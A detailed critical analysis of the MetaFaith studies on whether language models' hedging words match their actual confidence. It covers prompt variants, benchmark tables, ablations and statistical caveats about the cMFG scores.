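Liu and colleagues took the phrases and values from *Perception of probability words*, a 2023 survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, where each value is the average of people's ratings. The strategy description gives most values to 16 or more decimal places, and these decimals are consistent with an average over 123 responses. For example, the value for "highly likely" is 0.8708943089430895, which is 107.12 divided by 123. Averages of opinions aren't that precise, and the generated sample prompt rounds the values to four places.

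The phrases are unevenly spread. "Likely", "probably" and "probable" are within 0.03 of each other, while nothing on the list falls between 0.25 and 0.51, so a model with a confidence of 0.4 has no close match. The list also leaves out some of the most common hedges in English, including "possibly", "maybe" and "I think".

However, these gaps hardly limit the score. Suppose a model's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the judge rates each phrase at its listed value. A model that always chose the closest wording, whether a listed phrase or a plain statement, would score about 0.97. With only three wordings (a plain statement, "about even" and "almost no chance"), it would still score about 0.89. Choosing the right phrase for each answer therefore matters much more than having many phrases.

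The versions differ in how strictly the model must follow the list. The strategy description allows "other similar phrases". The sample prompt from the generator omits this option and tells the model to choose from the set. The version in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* is almost identical to that sample but says "Choose only from" the set. Read literally, it requires one of the phrases in every answer, so a fully confident model could say nothing stronger than "almost certain" and would score 0.92 instead of 1.

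That version also keeps the phrase "every answer you give", although the study scores the trace. In the combined condition, the system prompt asks the model to hedge in its answer, and the perception prompt asks it to hedge in its reasoning.

### One question with and without the system prompt

Liu and colleagues published several answers that GPT-4o-Mini gave to questions from PopQA, all with the basic prompt and no metacognitive system prompt. In one example, the input was the question "Who was the producer of Yuva?", followed by the basic prompt and then the word "Answer". The model's answer was "A.R. Rahman."

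The judge rated the reply's decisiveness at 1.0, but the model's confidence was 0.40, so F is 0.40. Rahman was the most common name in the further answers. Several named Mani Ratnam, two of them with a hedge, and the rest named other people. The model could evidently hedge under this prompt, but it didn't in the reply that the judge rated.

In the MetaFaith version, the question and the basic prompt stay the same, and the system prompt might be the MetSens+Hedge sample. This sample contains a description of "a language model with high metacognitive sensitivity", the list of hedges and an instruction to use them. A model that followed it well could answer, "The chances are about even that A. R. Rahman produced Yuva." (This answer is invented because the published examples don't include one from MetaFaith.) If the confidence were still 0.40, F would be 0.89, but the answer would still be wrong.

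The confidence might not stay at 0.40, though. Some of the further answers contain hedges, so they almost certainly came from the basic prompt too. If the researchers also resample with the new system prompt, the answers may agree more or less often than before. A prompt can then change the score by changing what the model answers, even if the model's wording matches its confidence no better.

For GPT-4o-Mini, at least, the further answers look like random draws rather than the output of standard beam search, which would not allow "A.R. Rahman" to appear several times in identical form.

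Sometimes the basic prompt is enough. When asked who wrote the screenplay for *Partner*, the model answered "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar." Its decisiveness was 0.25 and its confidence 0.10, which gives an F of 0.85.

In a third example, the scoring penalized a reasonable answer. Asked who wrote *The New Troy*, the model replied that the authorship was uncertain and that the title might refer to various works. Its further answers also said that the author was uncertain or unknown. The judge counted these as agreement, so the model's confidence was 1.0, but its decisiveness was 0.35 and F was therefore only 0.35. Liu and colleagues present this as a case of low decisiveness and high confidence, but the model had consistently failed to name an author and had said so. A system prompt that made models admit ignorance more often could lower their scores in this way.

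### Why the prompts might work

A model may have an internal signal of its own confidence, and the prompt may get it to use this signal. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* describes the metacognitive prompts as telling models that they have "privileged access" to such signals. If so, hedges should appear mainly on answers that change when resampled, and the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence should rise within each dataset.

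The signal would also have to be specific to the model. If GPT-4o-Mini's hedges predicted which of Gemini's answers would change just as accurately as they predicted which of its own would, they would show only that some questions are hard for most models. It is still unclear how much self-knowledge models have. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues, cites some studies that find behaviour resembling metacognition and others that find models are far from judging their own confidence effectively.

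Models have to assess a claim before making it when the hedge comes first, which makes it harder to word their confidence faithfully. In "It was probably A. R. Rahman", for example, the model writes "probably" before the name. M+Reflect lets it write down possible names first, which should be an advantage over MetSens if the prompts work by drawing on an internal signal.

A simpler explanation is that the prompts give models permission to hedge, so any clear request for hedging may be enough. In the conference version of their MetaFaith paper, Liu and colleagues suggest viewing faithful expression on request as an instruction-following task. If it is one, models that follow instructions better should improve more with these prompts. If the simpler explanation is right, it should also matter little what the model is told to consult, and "as a human would" should work about as well as "your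 OWN perception".

If the prompts only give models permission to hedge, models will hedge the answers they are sure of as readily as the ones they doubt. Their cMFG will still rise, but the rank correlation will stay close to zero.

The hedge list may also help by giving models a vocabulary for expressing confidence. This can't explain any effect of the perception prompt, M+Reflect or MetSens, none of which supplies a list. If it explains most of the gain from MetSens+Hedge, that gain should mostly remain without the metacognitive description and disappear without the list. Models should also start using "probably" for weaker claims if the prompt gives it a value of 0.3. Part of any gain could also come from the judge, because its scoring examples give some of the same phrases nearly the same values. But a vocabulary doesn't indicate which answers are doubtful, so the model would also need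 some source of that information.

Finally, the model may be playing a role. A MetSens prompt describes an expert who is keenly aware of their own uncertainty, and a model trained on human writing can imitate how such a person would answer. Careful experts hedge more on obscure subjects, so the model would hedge more on questions that look difficult. Because its answers often vary more on those questions too, role-play could raise even the rank correlation without any access to an internal signal.

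Researchers would need questions that look easy but produce scattered answers, or that look hard but get the same answer every time, to separate the two explanations. A model relying on an internal signal should hedge on the first kind and answer the second firmly, while a model playing a role should do the reverse. Researchers could also test other characters. The "shy and bashful" assistant has a reason to hedge but no special self-knowledge, so if it matched MetSens, the claim of high metacognitive sensitivity would be unnecessary.

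## Benchmark tests of perception prompts and other short instructions

Liu and colleagues first compared the four elicitation prompts with one another and with no uncertainty prompt. They tested 16 models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-Mini and 14 open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo2 and Tulu 3 families. Three of the ten datasets test factual knowledge (PopQA, SimpleQA and SelfAware), three contain multiple-choice science and exam questions (MMLU, SciQ and ARC-Challenge), and two contain maths problems (MATH and UMWP). The other two are HaluEval and SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. Each model answered 1,000 questions per dataset under each of the five conditions, which gives 800 cMFG scores.

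The table shows averages over the ten datasets for nine of the models. The last row averages all 16.

| Model | No prompt | Basic | Genuine | Human | Perception | Best per dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
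| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| OLMo2 7B Instruct | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| All 16 models | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

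Asking for uncertainty in almost any form raised the scores. Puzzling zeros on HaluEval lowered some of the averages. Without that dataset, Gemini's best score would be 0.67 instead of 0.61.

### What "best" means

The last column is the one Liu and colleagues discuss in their main text. For each model and dataset, they took whichever condition scored highest on the same 1,000 questions. One of the conditions has no uncertainty prompt, so the best score cannot be lower than the score without one. Llama 3.1 70B's best score on ARC-Challenge, 0.60, is its score with no uncertainty prompt.

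Choosing this way overstates what a user could expect. Suppose all five conditions work equally well on some dataset, but chance typically moves each measured score up or down by 0.04. The highest of the five will then be about 0.05 above the true value on average. It would be fairer to choose the prompt using half of the questions and score it on the other half.

The difference is large compared with the effect being measured. Across the 16 models, the best column is 0.12 above the no-prompt column, while the perception prompt used on every dataset gains 0.08. The remaining 0.04 comes from switching prompts between datasets, and some of it is probably luck. Liu and colleagues later use the best column as a baseline for their metacognitive prompts, where this selection makes the baseline harder to beat.

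### The perception prompt by itself

The perception prompt's average score (0.529) is only slightly higher than those of the human (0.521), basic (0.518) and genuine (0.515) prompts. It scored higher than the basic prompt for six models, lower for six and the same for four.

The perception prompt's small lead depends on three models. OLMo2 7B and Tulu 3 70B each scored 0.10 higher with it than with the basic prompt, and Tulu 3 8B scored 0.06 higher. The other 13 models scored slightly lower with it on average.

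The perception prompt's lead also depends on the type of question. On the three multiple-choice datasets, it scored 0.075 higher than the basic prompt, averaged over all 16 models. On the other seven datasets, it scored 0.016 lower. The biggest differences are on SciQ, where OLMo2 7B scored 0.13 with the basic prompt and 0.60 with the perception prompt, and Tulu 3 8B scored 0.11 and 0.49. Even reversed wording would score above 0.13 if every confidence bin were filled, so empty bins may have produced the two low scores. If so, part of the perception prompt's advantage could come from a change in which bins were filled rather than from better-chosen words.

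The perception prompt's advantage, if real, may not come from its appeal to the model's own perception. For OLMo2 7B, the human prompt scored the same as the perception prompt (0.56), although it tells the model to imitate people. The genuine prompt, which appeals to the model's internal confidence, did no better than the basic one. The human and perception prompts both ask for a "degree of confidence or uncertainty", whereas the other two ask for hedging. That difference could matter for a multiple-choice question, where a model that is sure of its answer has nothing to hedge. But the pattern doesn't hold for Tulu 3 70B, which improved substantially only with the perception prompt.

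### The regression on 800 scores

Liu and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to all 800 scores. It predicts each score as the sum of separate contributions from the prompt, the dataset, and the model's family, size, type of training and accuracy. They first adjusted accuracy for each dataset's average and for model size, to avoid counting the same influence twice.

The factors in the regression together account for 36.5% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.365). The four prompts contribute almost equally. Since every model answered every dataset under every condition, each prompt's contribution should be close to its simple average gain over no prompt, which is between 0.06 and 0.08 for all four.

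The predictions are not very precise. A mean squared error of 0.009 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.095, which is larger than any prompt's effect and nearly seven times the gap between the best and worst prompts. The regression also assumes that a prompt adds the same amount for every model and dataset, so it can't capture that the perception prompt helped OLMo2 7B on multiple-choice questions and slightly hurt the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

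Liu and colleagues conclude that the specific wording of the prompt is unimportant, and their results support this. Telling a model to rely solely on its own perception scores only about 0.01 higher on average than a plain request for hedging, and telling it to express itself as a human would scores nearly as high as the perception instruction. These small differences are consistent with the prompts mainly giving models permission to hedge.

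The models may still be using their internal confidence. The basic prompt begins "If you are uncertain", so a model that could check its own confidence might do so under all four prompts. The scores don't show whether this happens, because gains this small could arise without any self-knowledge. A model that sounds certain about everything would gain about 0.07 by adding "probably" to a randomly chosen third of its answers.

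### Did the models hedge the right answers?

Liu and colleagues report that the basic prompt made models less decisive overall. On average, the models still sounded more confident than they were, most of all in answers with low faithfulness. The researchers judge that even with the best prompts, models failed to hedge effectively when they were unsure.

The rank correlations between decisiveness and confidence are close to zero for 14 of the 16 models, but they compare dataset averages rather than single answers. The published p-values are consistent with a sample of about 50 averages per model, which would be one for each combination of dataset and condition. If the conditions were pooled this way, the correlations would also be weaker because a prompt that makes a model hedge more on every dataset changes its decisiveness without necessarily changing its confidence. This adds variation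 unrelated to whether the two match.

The exceptions are the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.65, and an early training stage of Tulu 3 8B, with 0.40. Neither scored high on faithfulness. The Llama model scored between 0.45 and 0.49 under all five conditions, even though its answers sounded more decisive on the datasets where its confidence was higher.

Some models declined to answer when asked to hedge. The conference version of Liu and colleagues' paper reports that models declined about 1% of questions without an uncertainty prompt and about 7% with the basic prompt. (The earlier version put the rate at no more than 5% in any setting.) Some models declined questions they had answered correctly without the prompt, which lowered their accuracy. cMFG leaves out declined questions, so the basic prompt is scored on a slightly different set of answers. If models mostly decline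 when they are least sure, the missing answers come from the low-confidence bins, which usually contain few answers and so have a large effect on the score.

### Model size and training

Liu and colleagues find that larger models within a family are slightly more faithful, though their best scores don't rise with size in every family. The best score for Qwen2.5 Instruct rises from 0.59 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.61 at 7 billion and 0.62 at 72 billion, and the best score for Llama 3.1 Instruct rises from 0.60 to 0.61. Between the smaller and larger versions, the best score falls from 0.60 to 0.59 for OLMo2 and from 0.55 to 0.50 for Tulu 3. With the perception prompt alone, no family gains more than 0.02 from size.

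Training matters more. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, scored lower than versions trained to follow instructions. With the perception prompt, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.45 and the instruction-trained version scored 0.56. For Qwen2.5 7B, the scores were 0.54 and 0.57. This makes sense if expressing uncertainty on request depends partly on following instructions.

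The type of training also seems to matter. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B started from the same base model, but Tulu 3 scored lower under every condition. Liu and colleagues describe Tulu 3 as often more reluctant to express uncertainty.

They also tested the 8B Tulu 3 model after each of its three training stages. The first stage used example answers, the second used pairs of better and worse answers, and the third used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked. The best scores rose from 0.52 to 0.53 to 0.55, which they take as a sign that reinforcement learning may help models follow requests for uncertainty. The evidence for this is thin, because the perception scores rose by similarly small steps, from 0.46 to 0.48 to 0.49, and the basic prompt's scores rose from 0.46 to 0.48, then fell to 0.43 after reinforcement learning.

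Task difficulty had no consistent effect on faithfulness. Across datasets, the correlation between a model's faithfulness and its accuracy ranged from −0.61 for one Tulu 3 model to 0.52 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

### Twelve longer strategies

Liu and colleagues tested the twelve longer strategies on five models, using only the three factual datasets. The table's first column of numbers gives the average score over all models and datasets, and the second gives the smallest and largest change from the basic prompt for any one model.

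| Strategy | Average | Change by model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic prompt alone | 0.58 | |
| Worked examples with reasoning | 0.64 | +0.02 to +0.08 |
| Step-by-step procedure | 0.63 | +0.01 to +0.07 |
| "Perfect internal model" of certainty | 0.63 | 0.00 to +0.08 |
| Promise of a reward | 0.63 | +0.04 to +0.07 |
| Filler words allowed | 0.62 | +0.02 to +0.08 |
| "Strong metacognitive awareness" | 0.61 | +0.01 to +0.07 |
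| Light-bulb metaphor | 0.61 | −0.02 to +0.07 |
| Memory of an overconfident mistake | 0.61 | −0.01 to +0.07 |
| Worked examples | 0.61 | −0.05 to +0.06 |
| Invented persona | 0.61 | 0.00 to +0.05 |
| Answer, then revise | 0.59 | −0.05 to +0.07 |
| Shy personality | 0.57 | −0.04 to +0.04 |

No strategy raised any model's average by more than about 0.08, and none was best for every model. The step-by-step procedure was best for Qwen2.5 7B, the promise of a reward for Llama 3.1 8B, and the examples with reasoning for Llama 3.1 70B. The examples with reasoning beat the basic prompt in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the promise of a reward did so in 14 and tied in the other. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that no prompt worked systematically across all settings slightly understates how consistent these two strategies were. The gains were small, though, and may be slightly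 inflated, because the scores for most strategies come from their best wording only.

The examples with reasoning describe how someone thinks through their uncertainty before answering. This reasoning seems to have made them useful, since plain examples did less well and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 0.05. Liu and colleagues tried up to 20 examples in early tests and found only marginal gains over four. Combining several strategies didn't help.

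The two strategies that tell the model it has self-knowledge averaged 0.63 and 0.61. Promising a reward and allowing fillers such as "uh" did about as well without mentioning self-knowledge. The shy personality did worse than the basic prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Mini, so giving a model a reason to be hesitant doesn't always improve the score. But for Qwen2.5 7B, the shy personality did as well as the claim of a "perfect internal model".

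Prompt length may not explain the differences in scores. On the same models and datasets, the one-sentence genuine prompt averaged 0.62, slightly above the average for the longer strategies. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it reached 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the best longer strategy. The perception prompt averaged 0.58, the same as the basic prompt.

### Do factual calibration methods harm faithfulness?

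The test of factual calibration methods described earlier covered four models and four datasets. Two of the three methods lowered cMFG sharply, and Liu and colleagues say that such methods "harm" faithful calibration. A lower score can mean that the wording got worse, or that the researchers compared the same wording with a different estimate of confidence.

The conference version of the MetaFaith paper explains that Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR), which weights words by relevance, lowered the confidence estimates without affecting decisiveness. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1961", and 18 of 20 further answers agree. Resampling gives a confidence of 0.9 and a faithfulness of 0.9. If SAR puts the confidence at 0.2, faithfulness falls to 0.2, but the user reads the same sentence. SAR's scores of 0.10 to 0.17 therefore show that its estimates don't match the models' wording,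 but not that SAR made the wording less faithful.

The same applies to temperature scaling, which improved half of the scores. Liu and colleagues call this improvement in "reverse" because the method moved the confidence estimates closer to the wording, so users would see no benefit.

Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) prompts a model to gather facts and reflect. Liu and colleagues report that it made answers more decisive, because its prompts encourage explanation but not necessarily doubt. More decisive answers would be a real harm if the models' confidence stayed the same. This is harder to judge for FaR because its confidence was measured with P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, instead of with resampling.

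The appendix of the earlier version gives PopQA scores for the same four models with the basic prompt and P(True) but without FaR, which allows a rough separation.

| Model | Basic prompt, resampling | Basic prompt, P(True) | FaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

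Changing the estimate alone produced most or all of the drop for the three open models. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored higher with FaR than with P(True) alone. Only GPT-4o-Mini's score fell much further when FaR was added. The comparison is approximate, because FaR may have used a slightly different form of P(True) and empty bins may distort all the low scores. To find out whether FaR harms faithfulness, researchers would need to keep the resampling method and measure how FaR changes the wording and the agreement between answers.

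The narrower conclusion, that improving factual calibration doesn't automatically make a model's wording faithful, still holds. SAR and temperature scaling don't change the wording, so they couldn't have improved it.

### Newer models and later work

The conference version of Liu and colleagues' paper adds GPT-5, GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored 0.46 to 0.48 without an uncertainty prompt, much like the older models, and 0.60 to 0.64 with the best prompt for each dataset. All three can reason before they answer, so these results are only weak evidence about newer non-reasoning models. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of the four wordings on such models.

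Later papers have mostly looked for alternatives to short instructions. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) criticises hedging prompts as black boxes that offer "no principled control over the output". Its method rewrites the model's finished answer so that the wording fits a separate confidence signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* trains models to attach a faithful confidence score to each sentence, and a second model turns the scores into hedges. Both methods determine how confident an answer should sound before wording it, whereas a perception prompt leaves both steps to the model.

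## Benchmark tests of metacognitive system prompts

The short requests for uncertainty raised average scores by 0.06 to 0.08, and their wording made little difference. Liu and colleagues then tested whether a metacognitive system prompt could raise scores further. They kept the same ten datasets, judge and scoring method, but left out the two base models because only the other 14 had been trained to follow detailed instructions. Each of the 14 received the basic prompt in the task and the MetSens+Hedge system prompt, which combines the metacognitive description with the hedge list.

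The MetaFaith scores below are averages over the ten datasets and 20 versions of the system prompt. "Best per dataset" is again the highest score among the four short instructions and no prompt, chosen separately for each dataset.

| Model | Basic | Best per dataset | MetaFaith | Accuracy, basic | Accuracy, MetaFaith |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
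| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
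| OLMo2 7B Instruct | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| OLMo2 13B Instruct | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Tulu 3 8B, first training stage | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Tulu 3 8B, second training stage | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

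Every model scored higher with MetaFaith than with the basic prompt. The gain was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B (0.07) and largest for Tulu 3 70B (0.24). Compared with no uncertainty prompt, the largest gain was 0.30, for OLMo2 7B. MetaFaith beat the basic prompt in 133 of the 140 combinations of model and dataset, tied in two and lost in five, always on SciQ or SuperGLUE. The short instructions had much less consistent effects. MetaFaith's averages were also higher than the best-per-dataset scores for all 14 models, although the way those scores were selected favours that baseline.

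Liu and colleagues report a standard error of at most 0.01 across versions of the prompt. If this is the standard error of an average over 20 versions, the scores of single versions could have a standard deviation of up to about 0.045 (0.01 times the square root of 20). Someone who uses only one of these prompts could therefore get a score several hundredths above or below the published one. The standard error also doesn't include chance variation from the choice of questions.

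### Where the 61% comes from

Liu and colleagues report that MetaFaith improves faithfulness by up to 61%, but don't say which baseline they used. The figure matches the increase for Tulu 3 70B, whose scores on ten datasets average 0.391 with the basic prompt and 0.628 with MetaFaith. This is the largest increase over the basic prompt for any model. The largest increase over no prompt can't be 61%, because OLMo2 7B's average rose by 83% on that comparison.

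Some of Tulu 3 70B's basic scores look unreliable. It scored 0.14 on MMLU and 0.13 on SciQ, but even the least faithful possible wording should get about 0.25 if every confidence bin contains answers. Without these two datasets, its average rises from 0.46 to 0.64, an increase of about 41%.

The same problem affects other models. Ten of the 140 basic scores are below 0.25, and those ten combinations account for 26% of MetaFaith's total gain. Without them, the average gain over the basic prompt is 0.11 instead of 0.14. If empty bins caused the low scores, a system prompt could raise those scores without making the wording match the confidence any better, just by making a model's further answers vary more and so fill more bins.

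More than half of Gemini 2.0 Flash's average gain came from one dataset, HaluEval, where its score rose from 0.00 to 0.68. On the other nine datasets, a one-sentence prompt asking Gemini to express confidence "as a human would" worked as well as MetaFaith's metacognitive system prompt, averaging 0.66 to MetaFaith's 0.65. The best short prompt for each dataset averaged 0.67. GPT-4o-Mini had a similar jump on HaluEval, from 0.10 to 0.65, but its average on the other nine datasets also rose, from 0.55 to 0.64.

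MetaFaith also did better than the twelve longer prompting strategies. On the five models and three factual datasets used to test those strategies, MetaFaith averaged 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the basic prompt and 0.64 for the best of the longer strategies, worked examples with reasoning. MetaFaith's gain over the basic prompt was thus about twice that of the worked examples. Gemini was again an exception, averaging 0.72 on these datasets with the one-sentence genuine prompt and 0.70 with MetaFaith.

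### Effects on accuracy

A prompt that encourages doubt could make a model less accurate, for example by leading it to decline questions it can answer. With MetaFaith, accuracy rose for nine models, fell for four and stayed the same for GPT-4o-Mini. The changes ranged from a loss of 4 percentage points for both OLMo2 models to a gain of 8 points for Qwen2.5 7B. Liu and colleagues conclude that MetaFaith largely preserves accuracy, which is a fair description of the average result. However, their baseline is the basic prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the models would be with no uncertainty prompt.

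The gains in accuracy are harder to explain than the losses, since a description of the model's self-awareness gives it no new facts. Grading may be part of the reason. The judge marks an answer as correct if it contains text equivalent to any accepted answer, and the MetSens+Hedge strategy allows several hedges in one response. A reply that A. R. Rahman probably produced *Yuva*, but that there is a little chance it was Mani Ratnam, contains the right name and could count as correct. It is unclear how often models answered this way.

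Whatever the cause, these changes show that the system prompt affected the models' answers as well as their wording, so some of the gain in faithfulness may have come from changes in intrinsic confidence.

### Three strategies and a control

The main experiment used only MetSens+Hedge. Liu and colleagues compared it with the other two strategies on PopQA, using four models. They also ran HedgeOnly, the control that keeps the hedge list but drops the metacognitive description, and checked by hand that its prompts didn't mention metacognition. The table gives a range where the prompts written by GPT-4o and those written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet had different averages.

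| System prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-Mini | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (basic prompt only) | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| HedgeOnly | 0.66–0.67 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.60 | 0.68–0.69 |
| M+Reflect | 0.68–0.69 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.72–0.73 |
| MetSens | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.73 |
| MetSens+Hedge | 0.72–0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63–0.64 | 0.72–0.74 |

All four kinds of system prompt clearly beat the basic prompt alone. MetSens+Hedge did best for the first three models. For Llama 3.1 70B, it scored 0.72 with GPT-4o's prompts and 0.74 with Claude's, while plain MetSens scored 0.73 with both. Liu and colleagues say MetSens+Hedge is consistently the best strategy, which isn't quite true for this model.

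M+Reflect, which asks the model to reflect before answering, had a slightly lower average on all four models than the prompt that simply tells the model it has high metacognitive sensitivity. The gap was never more than 0.015. Which model generated the prompts also made little difference. The largest difference was for M+Reflect on Qwen2.5 1.5B, where GPT-4o's prompts scored 0.62 and Claude's 0.58.

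### How much the metacognitive description adds

Liu and colleagues conclude from the control that metacognitive framing is "a crucial component" of MetaFaith. Averaged over the two generators, MetSens+Hedge scored 0.04 to 0.07 higher than HedgeOnly for each model, so the metacognitive description does help, but most of the improvement over the basic prompt remains without it.

| Model | Gain from HedgeOnly | Gain from MetSens+Hedge | Share that remains without the description |
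| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.065 | 0.125 | 52% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.115 | 0.180 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.090 | 0.125 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.155 | 0.200 | 78% |

Across the four models together, about two thirds of the gain remains when the description is removed. For each generator's prompts taken separately, the share ranges from 46% to 84%. These percentages are rough because the published scores have only two decimals.

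MetSens does the opposite, removing the hedge list and keeping the description. It retains 72% of the gain for Gemini, 83% for GPT-4o-Mini, 76% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and all of it for Llama 3.1 70B, or about 85% overall. By this comparison, the description contributes more than the list, but most of the gain remains when only one of them is removed.

The gains from the two components overlap heavily. For GPT-4o-Mini, the list alone adds 0.115 and the description alone adds 0.15. If they worked independently, the two together would add 0.265, but they add only 0.18. The overlap is even greater for Llama 3.1 70B, where the separate gains sum to 0.355 and the combined gain is 0.20. Both components could be producing the same change in the model's behaviour, such as more frequent hedging, or a ceiling on the scores could be limiting the combined gain.

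Liu and colleagues' tables are also inconsistent. The main experiment tested MetSens+Hedge on PopQA with the same four models as the ablation, but three of its scores are lower: 0.70 for Gemini, 0.72 for GPT-4o-Mini and 0.68 for Llama 3.1 70B. The differences are about 0.03 to 0.05, nearly as large as the effect of the metacognitive description. For Llama 3.1 70B, the main experiment's MetSens+Hedge score equals the ablation's HedgeOnly score. The ablation's own figures are the better comparison if the researchers ran both strategies under the same conditions. Still, the discrepancy makes an effect of about 0.05 less certain than the small standard errors suggest.

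### What the ablation implies about why the prompts work

MetSens does well without the list, which it shouldn't if the list's vocabulary explained most of the gain, even though the gain mostly survives without the description. The models apparently already had the vocabulary they needed. The judge's scoring examples give some of the listed phrases nearly the same values as the list does. That may help MetSens+Hedge a little, but it can't account for the success of prompts without the list.

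Permission to hedge is a better explanation, but it needs one change, because the basic prompt used in every condition already gives permission. A system prompt can add pressure by repeating the request more insistently and at greater length. This would explain why either the list or the description alone provides most of the benefit.

The earlier test of longer strategies supports this. It included a system prompt that promised a reward for faithful wording but contained neither a hedge list nor a claim about self-knowledge. On PopQA, this prompt raised the scores of Gemini, GPT-4o-Mini and Llama 3.1 70B by 0.07 to 0.08, roughly half of what MetSens+Hedge achieved. The HedgeOnly prompts may also have done more than list phrases, because the generator's instructions still asked for prompts that help a model express its confidence faithfully. A cleaner control would be a system prompt of similar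 length that firmly asks for hedging without a hedge list or a claim about self-knowledge.

If the prompts worked by drawing on an internal confidence signal, M+Reflect should have had an advantage, but it had none. This is only weak evidence against the signal, though, because the 250-token limit left little room for reflection.

The description's share of the gain could come from a real signal or from role-play. Removing the description takes away both, so the ablation can't separate them.

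Results for two of the longer strategies, the "perfect internal model" and "strong metacognitive awareness" prompts, also cast doubt on the idea that MetSens works because it tells the model it has self-knowledge. Like MetSens, both were system prompts used with the basic prompt, and they make almost the same claim. Yet on PopQA they scored 0.03 to 0.10 below MetSens for the three models included in both tests. The gap is more striking because their scores came from their best wording, while the MetSens scores were averages. Either the claim alone isn't enough, or its wording matters more than Liu and colleagues suggest.

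MetaFaith's gains over the basic prompt show no clear pattern with model size. They grow slightly with size for Qwen2.5, from 0.07 to 0.10, but shrink from 0.20 to 0.14 for OLMo2 and are almost identical for the two sizes of Tulu 3. The models that scored lowest with the basic prompt gained the most. More capable models might gain more if faithful expression depends on how well a model follows instructions, but size is only a crude measure of that ability.

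### Whether wording came to track confidence

A higher cMFG could mean that models learned to hedge their doubtful answers, or only that they moved all their wording towards the middle of the scale. Liu and colleagues don't report the data needed to tell which happened. Their appendix plots average decisiveness with no prompt and with the basic prompt, but not with MetaFaith, and they don't give the correlation between decisiveness and confidence under MetaFaith.

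The scores are consistent with both possibilities. The 14 model averages range from 0.39 to 0.60 with the basic prompt and from 0.63 to 0.69 with MetaFaith. Suppose a model makes one assertion per answer and its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If it attached "very good chance" to every assertion, it would score 0.66, the average for MetaFaith. If it always wrote "we believe", it would score 0.69, the highest average of any model. But a model whose decisiveness rose steadily from 0.68 to 1.0 as its confidence rose would also score 0.66, and a reader could use its wording to rank its answers in exact order of confidence.

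Under the same assumptions, wording that never varies can score at most 0.75. Only two of the 140 MetaFaith scores are higher, both from Qwen2.5 72B (0.77 on MMLU and 0.79 on SciQ). They are the strongest evidence in the table that a model matched its hedges to its confidence, but that evidence is weak, because unvarying wording can score up to about 0.80 if answers bunch together within the bins.

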